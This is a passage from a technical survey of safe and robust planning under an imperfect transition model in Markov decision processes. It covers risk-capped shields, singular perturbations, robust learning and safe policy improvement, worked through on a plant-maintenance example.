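Adding up the one-step risks along a path makes the opposite mistake and can overstate the risk. Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu (2016), in *Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints*, use this approximation for sets of kernels that all allow the same transitions. They limit the largest sum of worst-case one-step risks along any possible path. The sum is never below the true risk, so every policy the method accepts meets the cap. But it counts later risks in full, although the agent may never reach them. In one of their examples, a policy with a worst-case risk of 0.51 has a sum of 0.6, so the method rejects it under a cap of 0.55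 even though the policy meets that cap. In the plant, repairs can fail any number of times in a row, which makes the largest sum infinite, so the method rejects repairing as well as working.

### Why the best policy may need memory and randomisation

Dimitrova and colleagues also show that an exact solution may have to randomise. In their example, a safe action reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and never leads to an error state. The best risky action reaches the goal with probability 0.9025 and an error state with probability 0.0975. If the probability of error is capped at 0.05, an agent that always makes the same choice has to take the safe action. An agent that chooses between the two by tossing a fair coin has an error probability of 0.04875 and reaches the goal with probability 0.60125, about twice that of the safe action.

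They state that such constraints also require memory but give no example. The plant is one. Each step in D carries a risk of 0.001, so a cap of 0.02 allows 20 steps there on average. Repairing takes about 10 of them, which leaves about 10 for working. The next table compares four policies under the true kernel with γ = 0.99.

| Policy in D | Value | Probability of ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Always work | 0.9099 | 1 |
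| Always repair | 0.8919 | 0.0099 |
| Repair with probability 0.4905 at each step, otherwise work | 0.8936 | 0.0200 |
| Work for ten steps, then always repair | 0.8938 | 0.0198 |

The last policy has the highest value of the three that meet the cap, and its actions must depend on how many steps have passed. Its advantage is tiny here, but the cause is general. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues explain that optimal memoryless policies may not exist because the reward is discounted and the risk is not. The extra output from working is worth more early, while an accident counts equally against the cap at any time, so the agent should work first and repair later.

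### A shield that keeps a budget

The 2025 shield adds a number to every state, which we can call the remaining budget. It starts at the cap p. With each action, the agent also chooses what its budget will be in every possible next state. There are two rules:

1. The expected next budget must not exceed the current one.
2. The budget in each state must be at least β, the upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from there. In a catastrophic state it must therefore be 1.

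Together these rules enforce the cap, because the expected budget never rises above p and every run that ends in catastrophe has a budget of 1. At most a fraction p of runs can therefore end in catastrophe. The second rule also ensures the agent always has a permitted action.

In the plant, an agent that works with a budget of 0.02 must set aside 0.001 × 1 for the possible accident. If the plant is still in D afterward, the agent's budget is (0.02 − 0.001)/0.999 ≈ 0.0190. After ten steps of work the budget is 0.0101, just above the 0.0099 required for repair. An eleventh step would lower it to 0.0092, so the shield removes the option to work.

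Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the cap if β is exact. If β is only an upper bound, the value of the best shielded policy approaches the optimum as β becomes more accurate, as long as some policy has a risk strictly below the cap.

The experiments tested the shield in six simulated tasks, with 81 to more than 100,000 states and caps between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded learner stayed within the cap throughout training and afterwards. In the four gridworld tasks, it reached or nearly reached the highest possible reward. Two standard methods for learning under constraints, one of which adjusts a penalty for violations, also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither maximised the reward in every task. The shield slowed learning considerably in two tasks where the direct route to the goal was too risky and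 the agent had to find a detour.

All of this assumes the planner knows the part of the kernel that affects safety. If the shield used the plant's nominal kernel, it would calculate a risk of zero in D and let the agent work forever.

### Shields for an uncertain kernel

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its shield keeps the same kind of budget but calculates the expected next budget under the worst kernel in an uncertainty set. If the true kernel is in the set, every policy the shield allows stays within the cap in the true process.

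They build the set by sampling each state and action in a simulator and putting a confidence interval around each transition probability. The guarantee then holds with the confidence level of the whole set, 95 per cent in their experiments. The method needs a finite model of everything relevant to safety. It also requires knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability a possible transition can have, since otherwise no sample could rule out an unseen transition.

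The shield may forbid policies that are safe under the true kernel but not under every kernel in the set. To bound any resulting loss of reward, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a coupling. Let η be the largest total-variation distance between a row of the true kernel and the corresponding row of any kernel in the set. Two coupled copies of the agent, one under the true kernel and the other under a kernel from the set, separate with probability at most η per step. Separation can affect whether a catastrophe occurs only before the agent reaches a catastrophe or a catastrophe-free group of states that it never leaves. If this takes at most H steps on average, the two probabilities of catastrophe differ by at most ηH.

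This resembles Kosoy's bound on the risk of an accident, which is the accident rate times the expected exposure time. But Kosoy's exposure time is for one good policy, while H must cover every deterministic policy the agent might use. In the plant, always repairing takes about 10 steps to settle and always working takes 1,000, so H is about 1,000. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also give a general formula for H, n/pⁿ, where n is the number of states and p is the smallest transition probability. For the plant, with n = 3 and p = 0.001, this gives three billion.

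The next step turns a policy that is safe only under the true kernel into one that is safe under the whole set. Suppose some policy stays below the cap by a margin κ under every kernel in the set. The agent tosses a coin at the start and follows this safer policy for the whole run with probability

ηH / (κ + ηH).

The safer policy's margin then offsets the other policy's possible excess. If η is 0.00001 in the plant, ηH and κ are both about 0.01, and the agent has to choose the safer policy about half the time.

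A version for discounted rewards does not depend on H. The agent follows the original policy for T steps and then switches to the safest one. The risk from model error is at most Tη plus the error in the lowest achievable risk, and switching loses at most γᵀ in normalised value. For the plant with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.00001, the best choice of T gives a bound of nearly 0.3 on the total loss. Always repairing, which the shield allows, loses only 0.018 compared with the best policy without a cap, so the bound greatly overstates the loss from shielding here.

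### Experiments with estimated kernels

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions each of a data-buffer task, a gridworld with bombs and a game of Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The shields didn't have to model the whole task. In Pacman, the coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways but don't affect safety, so the shield used 4,624 states that recorded only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost.

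The robust shields met the required probability of safety in every task where they could be built. The 2025 shield, used for comparison, treated the estimated probabilities as exact. It often earned high rewards, but with small to moderate samples it frequently exceeded the cap. Treating the estimates as exact is the same mistake as planning with the nominal kernel, and adding a shield doesn't correct it.

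The measured safety rates are weaker evidence than the theorem. Each came from only 15 test episodes, too few to verify the 1 per cent cap used in one task. A policy that failed 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 63 per cent chance of completing 15 episodes without a failure.

### Too much caution

The main objection to robust shields is that they allow fewer actions as uncertainty grows, and beyond some point they allow none. In the plant, the agent may repair at accident rates up to 0.00204, but just above that rate no shield exists. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues had the same problem in a version of Pacman where the agent sometimes slips. With few samples, the uncertainty sets were so large that no policy could meet the cap. In other tasks, small samples did give a shield, but the agent earned less reward than it could have and was much safer than required.

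They reply that more data makes the sets smaller, and that with large samples their agents earned rewards close to those of an agent shielded with the true kernel. In the plant, with a 95 per cent interval for each probability, about 9,000 simulated repair attempts would bring the worst-case risk below 0.02 if accidents occurred at their expected rate. That many attempts would be easy to run in a simulator but impossible in a single real plant.

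They also prove that the shield loses no reward compared with the best policy that is safe for the whole set, provided that β is exact and the history in the simplified safety model determines the full history. Any remaining caution then comes from requiring safety for the whole set. To simplify the computation, their implementation uses the same future budgets for every action the agent might draw, which makes it slightly more restrictive than the shield in the theorem.

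If the uncertainty set includes models in which the safe state S can fail, even at a very small rate, an agent that runs forever ends in C with probability one in the worst case. No policy can then meet a cap below 1, and more data doesn't help unless it rules out those models. A cap that covers only a fixed number of steps can still be met. For example, if the cap applies to the first 10,000 steps and accidents in D happen at a rate of 0.001, always repairing keeps the probability of reaching C below 0.02 as long as S fails at most about once in a million steps.

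When no policy meets the cap, the planner must still choose an action in D, where every step is dangerous. The planner can then use u to find the action with the lowest worst-case risk. If the accident rate could be as high as 0.005, always repairing would have a worst-case risk of 0.048. This is more than twice the cap, but always working is still certain to end in ruin.

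## Errors that make an impossible transition possible

For an agent that always works in state D, any positive accident rate δ, however small, raises the probability of ruin from 0 to 1 and lowers the long-run average reward from 1 to 0. This happens because the transition from D to the catastrophic state C is impossible under the nominal kernel but possible under the true one. Only some of the five ways of handling model error permit errors of this kind.

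### The order of limits

Discounting removes the jump but not the problem behind it. The normalised value of always working is

(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γδ).

This value approaches 1 as δ approaches 0 with γ fixed, but approaches 0 as γ approaches 1 with δ fixed. The two limits don't commute, so when the accident rate is tiny and the horizon is very long, the value of working depends on how the two compare.

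Dividing the numerator and denominator by 1 − γ gives 1/(1 + δγ/(1 − γ)). Since γ/(1 − γ) is the horizon minus one, the accident rate times the horizon determines the value almost exactly when the horizon is long. If δ = c(1 − γ) for a constant c, the value approaches 1/(1 + c) as the horizon grows, which can be any number between 0 and 1 depending on c.

The value of always repairing approaches 0.9 as δ approaches 0 and γ approaches 1, in either order. For small δ and long horizons, repairing therefore becomes better than working once c exceeds 1/9. At an accident rate of one in a million, this happens at a horizon of about 111,000 steps. Abbad and El bahja, in *Policy Improvement Algorithm for Singularly Perturbed Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, likewise perturb the transition probabilities and the discount factor together. They study processes that split into separate parts without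 the perturbation, and define a limit problem to solve in place of the unperturbed one.

Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, use an expansion that shows how the discounted value approaches the average reward. For a fixed policy,

v(s) = g(s) + (1 − γ)h(s) + …,

where g(s) is the long-run average reward from state s and h is the bias function. Under the true kernel, working has g(D) = 0 and h(D) = 1/δ = 1,000, the total output before the plant is ruined. At γ = 0.9999, the first two terms give 0.1, close to the exact value of 0.091. At γ = 0.999 they give 1 instead of 0.5. As δ shrinks, h(D) grows without limit, so the average reward is a good guide only at horizons much longer than 1/δ.

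Avrachenkov and colleagues also show that the limit γ → 1 is discontinuous in its own right. One can find the optimal discounted values by solving a linear programme, which looks for the smallest values that satisfy

v(s) ≥ (1 − γ)r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′)

for every state and action. If one simply sets γ = 1, the rewards disappear from the constraints, and with non-negative values the solution is 0 everywhere. To get the optimal average reward, one has to keep the terms proportional to 1 − γ as a second set of constraints.

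### Regular and singular perturbations

Whether a small error causes a jump depends on the recurrent classes of the Markov chain that a policy produces. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and it keeps returning to every state in the set. Every finite chain eventually enters a recurrent class, and states outside these classes are called transient. A small perturbation is regular if it leaves the number of recurrent classes unchanged, and singular if it changes that number.

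If the agent always works, the nominal kernel has three recurrent classes, one each for D, S and C. Any positive accident rate makes D transient and leaves two, so the perturbation is singular. If the agent always repairs, D is transient under both kernels and the only recurrent classes are S and C, so the same error is regular. The error still adds the transition to C, but the average reward from D falls only from 0.9 to 0.891.

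A perturbation is singular if it changes the number of recurrent classes, which depends only on which transitions are possible. An error smaller than every positive nominal probability can't remove a transition, so it can be singular only if it adds one, though not every added transition makes it singular. Playing dead is another singular case, because the agent enters a state that looks like permanent shutdown but has a very small chance of leaving it.

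An error can also change which states are recurrent without changing the number of recurrent classes. In the earlier variant where the ruined plant can be rebuilt with probability 0.02 per step, if the agent always works, C is transient under the nominal kernel but recurrent under the true one. Under the true kernel, D and C form a single class, so the perturbation is still regular, and the plant spends 4.8 per cent of its time in C.

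Paul Schweitzer published the basic theorem for regular perturbations in 1968. For a chain with one recurrent class, let μ be the long-run distribution of states under the nominal transition matrix L, and μ′ the distribution under the true matrix L′. Then

μ′ − μ = μ′(L′ − L)Z,

where Z, the fundamental matrix, depends only on the nominal chain. The long-run distribution therefore changes at most in proportion to the error.

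The average reward obeys a similar formula. The nominal bias function satisfies h(s) + g = r(s) + Σ L(s, s′)h(s′), where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in s. Averaging this equation over μ′ gives

g′ − g = Σ μ′(s) Σ [L′(s, s′) − L(s, s′)] h(s′),

where g′ is the true average reward. If each row changes by at most ε in total variation, the average reward changes by at most ε times the range of h. In the plant that can be rebuilt, the range is 50, so the bound is 0.05, the same as for discounted values at long horizons.

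If the nominal chain has several recurrent classes, its average reward g can depend on the starting state. The true average reward then equals the average of the nominal g(s) over the true long-run distribution, plus the same correction as before. In the original plant, an agent that always works ends up in C, where g is 0. The drop in average reward from 1 to 0 comes entirely from the first term.

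Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar (1999) address the singular case in *Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes*, without any assumption about the recurrent classes. Their algorithms find a deterministic policy that maximises the average reward for all sufficiently small values of the perturbation. In the plant, this policy is to repair in D, which is optimal for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. The best average reward approaches 0.9 as δ approaches 0, but it is 1 at δ = 0.

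To use this result, a planner must know which transitions the error adds and in what proportions, but needn't know how large the error is. The drawback is that the policy is meant for an infinite horizon. If the accident rate is one in a billion and the horizon is 1,000 steps, repairing gives up about a tenth of the value to avoid a risk that hardly matters.

Long-run behaviour is also hard to predict when the nominal kernel allows every relevant transition but makes some of them very rare. Suppose that ruin and rebuilding each have probability one in a million per step. The plant then spends half its time in C. If rebuilding is really three times as likely, the share falls to a quarter, although the total-variation error is 0.000002. But if both probabilities are known to within 1 per cent of their size, the share is uncertain by only about half a percentage point. *Blockwise Perturbation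 Theory for Markov Chains* (1998) treats this contrast more generally. When a chain almost splits into separate parts, its long-run probabilities are generally sensitive to small errors, but not to errors that are small relative to whole blocks of the transition matrix.

### Nearly separable processes

In some processes a small error can never have lasting effects. Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, studies processes that are nearly separable:

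r(s, a) = r_S(s) + r_A(a) + a term of order ε,

P(· | s, a) = P_A(· | a) + a term of order ε.

At ε = 0, the reward is the sum of a state term and an action term, and the next state depends only on the action, so the same action is best in every state. Kantawala proves that always taking this action in the perturbed process loses at most Cε in average reward, for some constant C.

The proof expands the long-run distribution of each policy in powers of ε, as in the regular case. The first-order term has the wrong sign, but this doesn't affect the bound. Since there are finitely many deterministic policies, the same constant can be used to bound the change in average reward for all of them. The loss is at most twice that bound, for the same reason as in ordinary planning with a nominal model.

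The theorem assumes that every policy produces an irreducible chain, one that can get from any state to any other. This is a strong assumption because it requires the nominal kernel to give every transition a positive probability. If the agent always takes action a, the next state has the same distribution wherever the agent is, so the chain is irreducible only if a gives every state a positive probability.

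The bound holds without this assumption because the separable structure is enough. The current state affects only the current reward, so the optimal bias of a state is r_S(s) plus a constant. If only the transitions change, by at most η in total variation, the loss is at most 2η times the range of r_S, by the formula for the average reward. For example, if a crew resets the plant after every step, the next state depends only on the action. Ruin then eliminates one step of output, and working earns 0.999 per step at any horizon when the accident rate is 0.001.

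### When training never visits the bad state

A new transition may lead to a state that the agent never saw in training. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) prove that this can make robust learning impossible. Their agent interacts only with the nominal process and looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over a total-variation ball of radius ρ.

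The counterexample has a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0, and each episode lasts three steps. The agent starts in the good state, and under the nominal kernel it stays there. In the bad state, one of two actions returns it to the good state with probability p and the other with a lower probability q. The agent can't learn which action is better because it never visits the bad state during training.

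Under the worst kernel in the ball, the agent moves to the bad state with probability ρ at the first step. Choosing the wrong action there lowers the worst-case value by ρ(p − q). Since the agent can only guess, it loses an average of at least half this amount per episode in at least one of the two possible processes. With ρ = 0.1, p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this minimum loss is 0.035 per episode out of a possible total reward of 3, even after a million episodes. Lu and colleagues extend the construction to longer episodes and show that the loss over K episodes of H steps can grow in proportion to ρHK.

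The agent can guarantee less value in other processes, although it loses none in the training process. A learner that can sample the next state from any state and action avoids this problem because it can try both actions in the bad state directly.

Even when the bad state is reachable in training, learning can take too many episodes. Lu and colleagues note that if the nominal kernel leads there with probability 2⁻ᴴ, the agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H. They also report an essential flaw in an earlier proof that learning is efficient whenever training can lead to every state.

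Efficient learning becomes possible if the lowest optimal worst-case value across states is 0. The worst kernel can then move probability ρ to a state with value 0, where the agent's choice of action doesn't affect the guarantee. The worst-case expectation equals 1 − ρ times the lowest expectation over a smaller set of distributions, none of which makes any next state more than 1/(1 − ρ) times as likely as the nominal kernel does. A state with nominal probability 0 therefore has probability 0 under every distribution in this set.

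In the earlier example with three states worth 10, 5 and 0, the worst kernel in a ball of radius 0.1 gave an expected value of 8. The worst distribution in the smaller set leaves out the last state and assigns probabilities of 7/9 and 2/9 to the first two. Its expected value is about 8.89, and multiplying that by 0.9 gives 8 again. The learner can estimate this product using only states it sees in training.

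The assumption holds if the process has a state like C, with reward 0 and no way out. It can also hold without such a state, for example if the only way out of a state with reward 0 has nominal probability ρ or less, so that the worst kernel can reduce that probability to 0. An irreversible catastrophe makes this learning problem easier because the agent has nothing to learn in C. If the right control could rebuild the plant, the agent would have to learn which control that is without ever seeing a ruined plant.

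Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose required number of episodes, apart from constants and logarithms, is

min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × (number of states) × (number of actions) / (permitted error)².

The algorithm needs less data for a larger ball. With H = 100, a radius of 0.1 requires about a tenth as many episodes as a radius of 0.01, because frequent accidents in the worst case limit how much the states' values can differ. But the algorithm solves the problem for the uniform ball, and the solution for the plant is then to keep working.

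### Uncertainty sets that keep the nominal support

The other way to avoid unseen states is to exclude new transitions from the uncertainty set, as Kumar and colleagues recommend for grid worlds. The set then keeps the nominal support, meaning that no kernel in it gives positive probability to a transition that is impossible in the nominal model. Researchers have proved many results for total-variation balls under this restriction without drawing attention to it. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier work on efficient robust learning defined total variation through a general family of divergences, a definition that requires every state possible in testing to be possible in training. They prove that the dual formula for the worst case also holds without this restriction.

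In the plant, such a set excludes the catastrophe. It also favours working over repairing, because the probability that a repair succeeds can still fall within the set, while working keeps the single result it has under the nominal kernel.

If the planner gives C even a tiny nominal probability, such as one in a billion, a total-variation ball of radius 0.001 that keeps the support includes models in which that probability is about 0.001. The planner therefore needs to give the accident a nonzero probability, but doesn't need a good estimate of its rate. Sets that limit each probability to 1/(1 − ρ) times its nominal value are stricter. With ρ = 0.001, they keep the probability of C at about one in a billion.

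Errors of this kind also affect planners that search a tree of possible futures. In *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, Massas and Indelman (2026) build the tree by sampling next states from the nominal model. They combine all unsampled states into one and bound its value using the highest and lowest possible rewards. The resulting upper and lower bounds on the worst-case value are valid at any point in the search, and they meet once the tree includes every state.

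But sampling from the nominal model can never add a state that has zero probability in that model. Suppose the set allows a transition to C with probability 0.001. For 11 steps of working, the worst-case total reward then lies between 10.945 and 11, and further simulation can't narrow this range. If the set keeps the nominal support, the bounds meet at 11 and give no sign of the missing transition. Massas and Indelman's main comparison with other planners varies the probability, in the planner's model, that the agent slips on a frozen lake, so it tests wrong probabilities more than missing transitions.

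Robust shields also depend on knowing either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that a possible transition can have. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield loses little undiscounted reward if every kernel in the set allows the same transitions. Their bound for discounted rewards doesn't need this assumption.

If only the minimum probability is known, a planner can rule out further transitions once the observed ones account for enough of the total probability. Ruling out the transition to C would take about 6,600 trials of working without an accident if the minimum is 0.001, the overall confidence is 95 per cent and the permitted error is split equally among the plant's 18 combinations of state, action and next state.

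Ruling out accidents after enough trials without one is unsafe if the assumed minimum accident probability is too high. At a true accident rate of 0.0001, there is about a 52 per cent chance of seeing no accident in 6,600 trials. A planner who then rules out accidents and always works gets a value of 0.5 at a horizon of 10,000 steps, compared with about 0.9 for repairing. The assumed minimum has to be well below one divided by the horizon, and a lower minimum requires more trials.

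### What each approach assumes

| Approach | May the error add a transition? | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal plan with a loss bound | Yes, in any state | The error is small compared with one divided by the horizon, or the agent can recover |
| Worst kernel in a full total-variation ball | Yes, in any state | The planner allows for every new transition of the given size |
| Worst kernel in a set that keeps the support | No | The planner knows every possible transition |
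| Learning from an advisor | In dangerous states only | The agent soon leaves danger |
| Proof that safe states are still reached | Yes, but not out of the safe set | The agent already tends to reach safety quickly |
| Cap on the probability of catastrophe | Only if the uncertainty set includes it | The planner knows the possible transitions or their minimum probability |

The advisor approach and the proofs about safe states can tolerate newly possible transitions at long horizons because they concern agents that leave the dangerous states anyway. Those states are transient before and after the error, so the perturbation is regular for these agents.

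A planner has to know why a transition is missing from the model to decide whether to trust the nominal support. A robot that moves one square at a time can't jump across a room, so that transition can be excluded without more data. The transition from D to C may be missing only because nobody has recorded an accident, which is a much weaker reason to exclude it over a horizon of 10,000 steps than over 100.

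The question can matter less if the planner has other knowledge. If the accident rate is at most 0.1 divided by the horizon, always working loses less than 10 per cent of its value. If rebuilding a ruined plant takes 50 steps on average, the loss is at most 50δ at any horizon. A planner who knows neither fact but knows that S is safe can repair the valve. This loses at most about 0.1 in value if accidents are impossible, and saves almost 0.9 if they are possible and the horizon is long enough.

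## Where the bound on the error comes from, and in which distance

Every guarantee so far assumes a bound on the error, such as the radius of a ball, an accident rate or a confidence interval for each probability. This bound has to come from data, domain knowledge or an expert, and over a long horizon it has to be very small. Its size also depends on the distance used to measure the error, because two models can be very close in one distance and as far apart as possible in another.

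### Estimating a whole row of the kernel

Suppose the planner draws n independent samples of the next state for one state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as its nominal row. For any one event, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, states that the frequency exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). Total variation is the largest such excess over all events. With k possible next states there are 2ᵏ events, and two of them, the empty event and the certain one, can't be misestimated. Adding up the rest gives

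Pr(total-variation error ≥ ε) ≤ (2ᵏ − 2) e^(−2nε²).

Weissman and co-authors proved this inequality for L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. With ten possible next states, keeping the total variation error below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 5 million samples for each state and action. The number of samples grows roughly in proportion to k, the number of possible next states, and reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many samples. If the bound has to hold for 1,000 state-action pairs at once, each pair needs about 8.4 million samples, for a total of 8.4 billion.

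The inequality is fairly tight. When ten next states are equally likely, the average error after n samples is about 1.2/√n, so reducing even the average error to 0.001 takes about 1.4 million samples.

These numbers become impractically large at long horizons. With γ = 0.9999, the coupling bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if the error is at most 0.000005, which would take about 200 billion samples per row. A planner can find a good policy with a less accurate kernel, because sampling errors are random and partly cancel along a path, whereas the coupling bound allows for the case where they all do as much harm as possible. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* uses this cancellation to show that about a million samples per row are enough for the same loss, apart from constants and logarithms.

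Both calculations assume that the samples come from the same kernel that will govern the agent later. If the valve wears further after the data are collected, the old samples cannot bound the new error, however many there are.

### Ruling out one accident

Testing whether an accident is likely takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole row of transition probabilities. If accidents have probability 0.001 per trial, the probability of seeing none in n trials is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 0.05 after about 3,000 trials. A run of 3,000 trials without an accident therefore rules out a rate of 0.001 or more with 95 per cent confidence. The number of trials needed to rule out a rate of ε or more grows with 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² for estimating the row to within an error of ε.

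A failed test means an accident, which in the plant with the worn valve is the catastrophe. If the rate is 0.001, the chance of at least one accident during the 3,000 trials is 95 per cent. Even if the rate is only 0.0001, the test ruins the plant about a quarter of the time.

The test also takes too long to be useful to an agent with a single plant. Always working is justified only if the accident rate is below about 0.1 divided by the horizon, and confirming a rate that low takes about 30 horizons of work without an accident.

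The evidence therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as records of other plants, the physics of the valve or a simulator. A simulator makes it easy to run a million trials, but they provide no evidence about an accident that its programmers left out.

### Improving on a policy already in use

A planner may not need a small error if it only has to improve on the current policy. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, consider a company or hospital with data from its current policy, the baseline. They call a new policy safe if its value under the true kernel is at least the baseline's. The planner has an estimated kernel and a bound on the L1 error of each row. This bound may come from samples or domain knowledge.

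The usual test accepts a new policy if its worst-case value is at least the baseline's best-case value. This is stricter than necessary, because the two values may belong to different kernels and only one kernel can be true. If the errors are large, even the baseline fails the test against itself. Petrik and colleagues compare both policies under the same kernel instead and solve

max over policies π of min over kernels P in 𝒫 of [v(π, P) − v(π_B, P)],

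where π_B is the baseline and 𝒫 the uncertainty set. The baseline itself scores 0, so the best policy never has a negative score.

The solution may have to randomise. In one example with two possible kernels, the baseline earns 2 under the first and 1 under the second. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each improves on the baseline under only one kernel, so neither guarantees any gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an average gain of ½ under either kernel.

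Solving this problem is NP-hard, even when the errors in different rows are independent. The same kernel has to apply to both policies, and a row that lowers the new policy's value may also lower the baseline's. If the planner knows exactly what the baseline does, the baseline's value is a constant and the problem becomes ordinary robust planning, which takes polynomial time.

The plant example shows how much less data this can require. Suppose that operators have always worked in D, that long records from many plants give the exact kernel for working, and that the planner knows S is safe. With γ = 0.9999, the baseline has a value of 0.091. The planner estimates that a repair succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise changes nothing. Even if all the error in this row is extra probability of moving to C, repairing has a higher value than the baseline as long as the total-variation error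 is below about 0.09. With three possible next states, some 300 trial repairs are enough to estimate the row that accurately at 95 per cent confidence.

Petrik and colleagues also bound the loss compared with the best policy under the true kernel. In normalised value it is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × (average error under the best policy + average error under the baseline),

where each average is over the states that the policy visits in the true process and the errors are bounds on total variation. The loss is also never more than the baseline's own. Large errors in states that neither policy visits therefore do no harm, whereas the simulation lemma takes the largest error anywhere.

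The method's weakness is that it guarantees only that the new policy will do no worse than the baseline. If the baseline ruins the plant, a policy that ruins it slightly later counts as safe. The data also cover only actions that people have tried. If nobody has ever repaired a valve, the planner can't bound the error for that action below 1, so it keeps running the plant without repairing the valve.

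### Asking for help

Asking a person can replace a lot of testing. In the plant with γ = 0.9999, an engineer who tells the planner that S cannot fail raises the worst-case value from 0.091 to 0.891, though this guarantee depends on the engineer being right. To guarantee even 0.81 by testing, the planner would have to show that S fails less than once in 100,000 steps, which takes about 300,000 steps in S without a failure.

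An agent that can ask a mentor at any step doesn't need to ask at all of them. Suppose the wear on a valve is a number between 0 and 1, drawn at random at each step. Working is fatal above some level of wear that the agent doesn't know, and repairing is harmless but reduces output. The mentor knows the level, works below it and repairs above it. The agent remembers the highest wear at which the mentor has worked and the lowest at which the mentor has repaired. It works below the first, repairs above the second and asks in between.

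This agent never makes a fatal mistake and always does what the mentor would do. If the critical level is 0.5 and all wear levels are equally likely, it asks the mentor about 18 times on average in the first 10,000 steps, and fewer than five times in the next 90,000. Its rate of asking falls towards zero.

A similar guarantee holds in much more general environments, even if the agent can never start over. The agent's performance approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. But the mentor's policy has to be simple enough to learn, and an answer about one state has to be useful in similar ones. If the right action in each state were unrelated to the right actions in the others, the agent would have to ask or guess in every new state. The order of the states matters too, because if the wear always fell in the interval where the agent is undecided, the agent would ask at every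 step.

The agent must also recognise when it is uncertain. Kosoy's agent asks its mentor when its hypotheses disagree, but a planner that treats the plant's nominal kernel as certain has no reason to ask. If the mentor is slow to answer, the agent also needs a harmless action to take while it waits, and D has none because every step carries the same risk.

### Outcomes that are nearly the same

To apply an answer to similar states, an agent needs a measure of how similar two states are, which total variation doesn't include. Suppose a model predicts that a vehicle will stop exactly 10 metres ahead, but it actually stops 1 millimetre further on. The predicted and true distributions have no outcome in common, so their total-variation distance is 1, the largest possible. The distance would also be 1 if the model had predicted a stop several kilometres away.

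In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel study which kinds of model convergence are enough to make a planner's loss tend to 0. They minimise costs and allow continuous states and actions. If the largest total-variation error over all states and actions tends to 0, the loss does too, even for an agent that gets only noisy observations of the state. For costs between 0 and 1, their bound on the normalised loss is 4γε/(1 − γ), twice the bound that follows from the simulation lemma.

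It isn't enough for the error to vanish for each state and action separately. In one counterexample, the action u is a number from 0 to 1, and the n-th model places the next state uniformly between uⁿ and 1 + uⁿ. As n grows, uⁿ tends to 0 for every u below 1, so for these actions the true kernel places the next state uniformly between 0 and 1. Costs are lowest between about 0.37 and 1.37. In every model, the planner can reach this interval by choosing an action slightly below 1, for which the model predicts an average cost of 1.1 per step. The true average is about 1.42. The error vanishes for any fixed action, but the planner chooses a different action in each model, and the error for that action stays large.

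Kara and Yüksel present this example as a failure of both the forecast and the policy. Strictly, only the forecast fails, since no action costs less than 1.42 under the true kernel. But the policy fails too if we add an action that costs 1.2 under every model and under the true kernel, because the planner always rejects it and loses about 0.22 per step, however large n is. This can't happen with finitely many states and actions, because if each separate error vanishes, so does the largest.

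### When small displacements are harmless

Weak convergence is less demanding than convergence in total variation. It requires only that the expected value of every bounded continuous function converge to its value under the limiting distribution. If a vehicle stops 1 millimetre from the right place, then a tenth of a millimetre, then a hundredth, and so on, the distribution of its stopping position converges weakly to that of a vehicle that stops in the right place, although the total-variation distance between the two remains 1. On finite state spaces the two kinds of convergence are equivalent, so the choice between them affects limits only in continuous problems.

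The choice of distance matters in continuous state spaces because people often learn models from samples. If the next state has a continuous distribution, any finite set of observed values has probability zero under it. The empirical distribution, which gives each of n observations probability 1/n, is therefore at total-variation distance 1 from the true distribution for every n, although it converges weakly to it with probability one. A planner who knows that the true distribution has a density can estimate the density and get convergence in total variation as well.

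Even when the models converge weakly to the true process, their optimal policies can perform badly in it. In one of Kara and Yüksel's counterexamples, the true process always moves to the point 1. In the n-th model, the agent can move to 1 − 1/n and stay there at no cost. An agent that starts at 0 never reaches 1 in the model, so its policy can be optimal for the model whatever it does at 1, including taking an action with a cost of 3. In the true process, the agent moves to 1 immediately and incurs that cost at every later step, while another policy would incur none.

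This is the old problem of a policy that is optimal from only one starting state. Kara and Yüksel prove that the loss does vanish if the model's policy is optimal from every starting state, provided that costs are bounded and continuous, the action set is compact, and the kernels are continuous. The models must also converge when the state and action are slightly perturbed. Alternatively, the planner can consider only policies whose actions change only slightly when the state changes slightly. Suitable noise in the agent's observations has a similar effect, because the agent then can't distinguish 1 from 1 − 1/n and so can't choose its action based on the difference.

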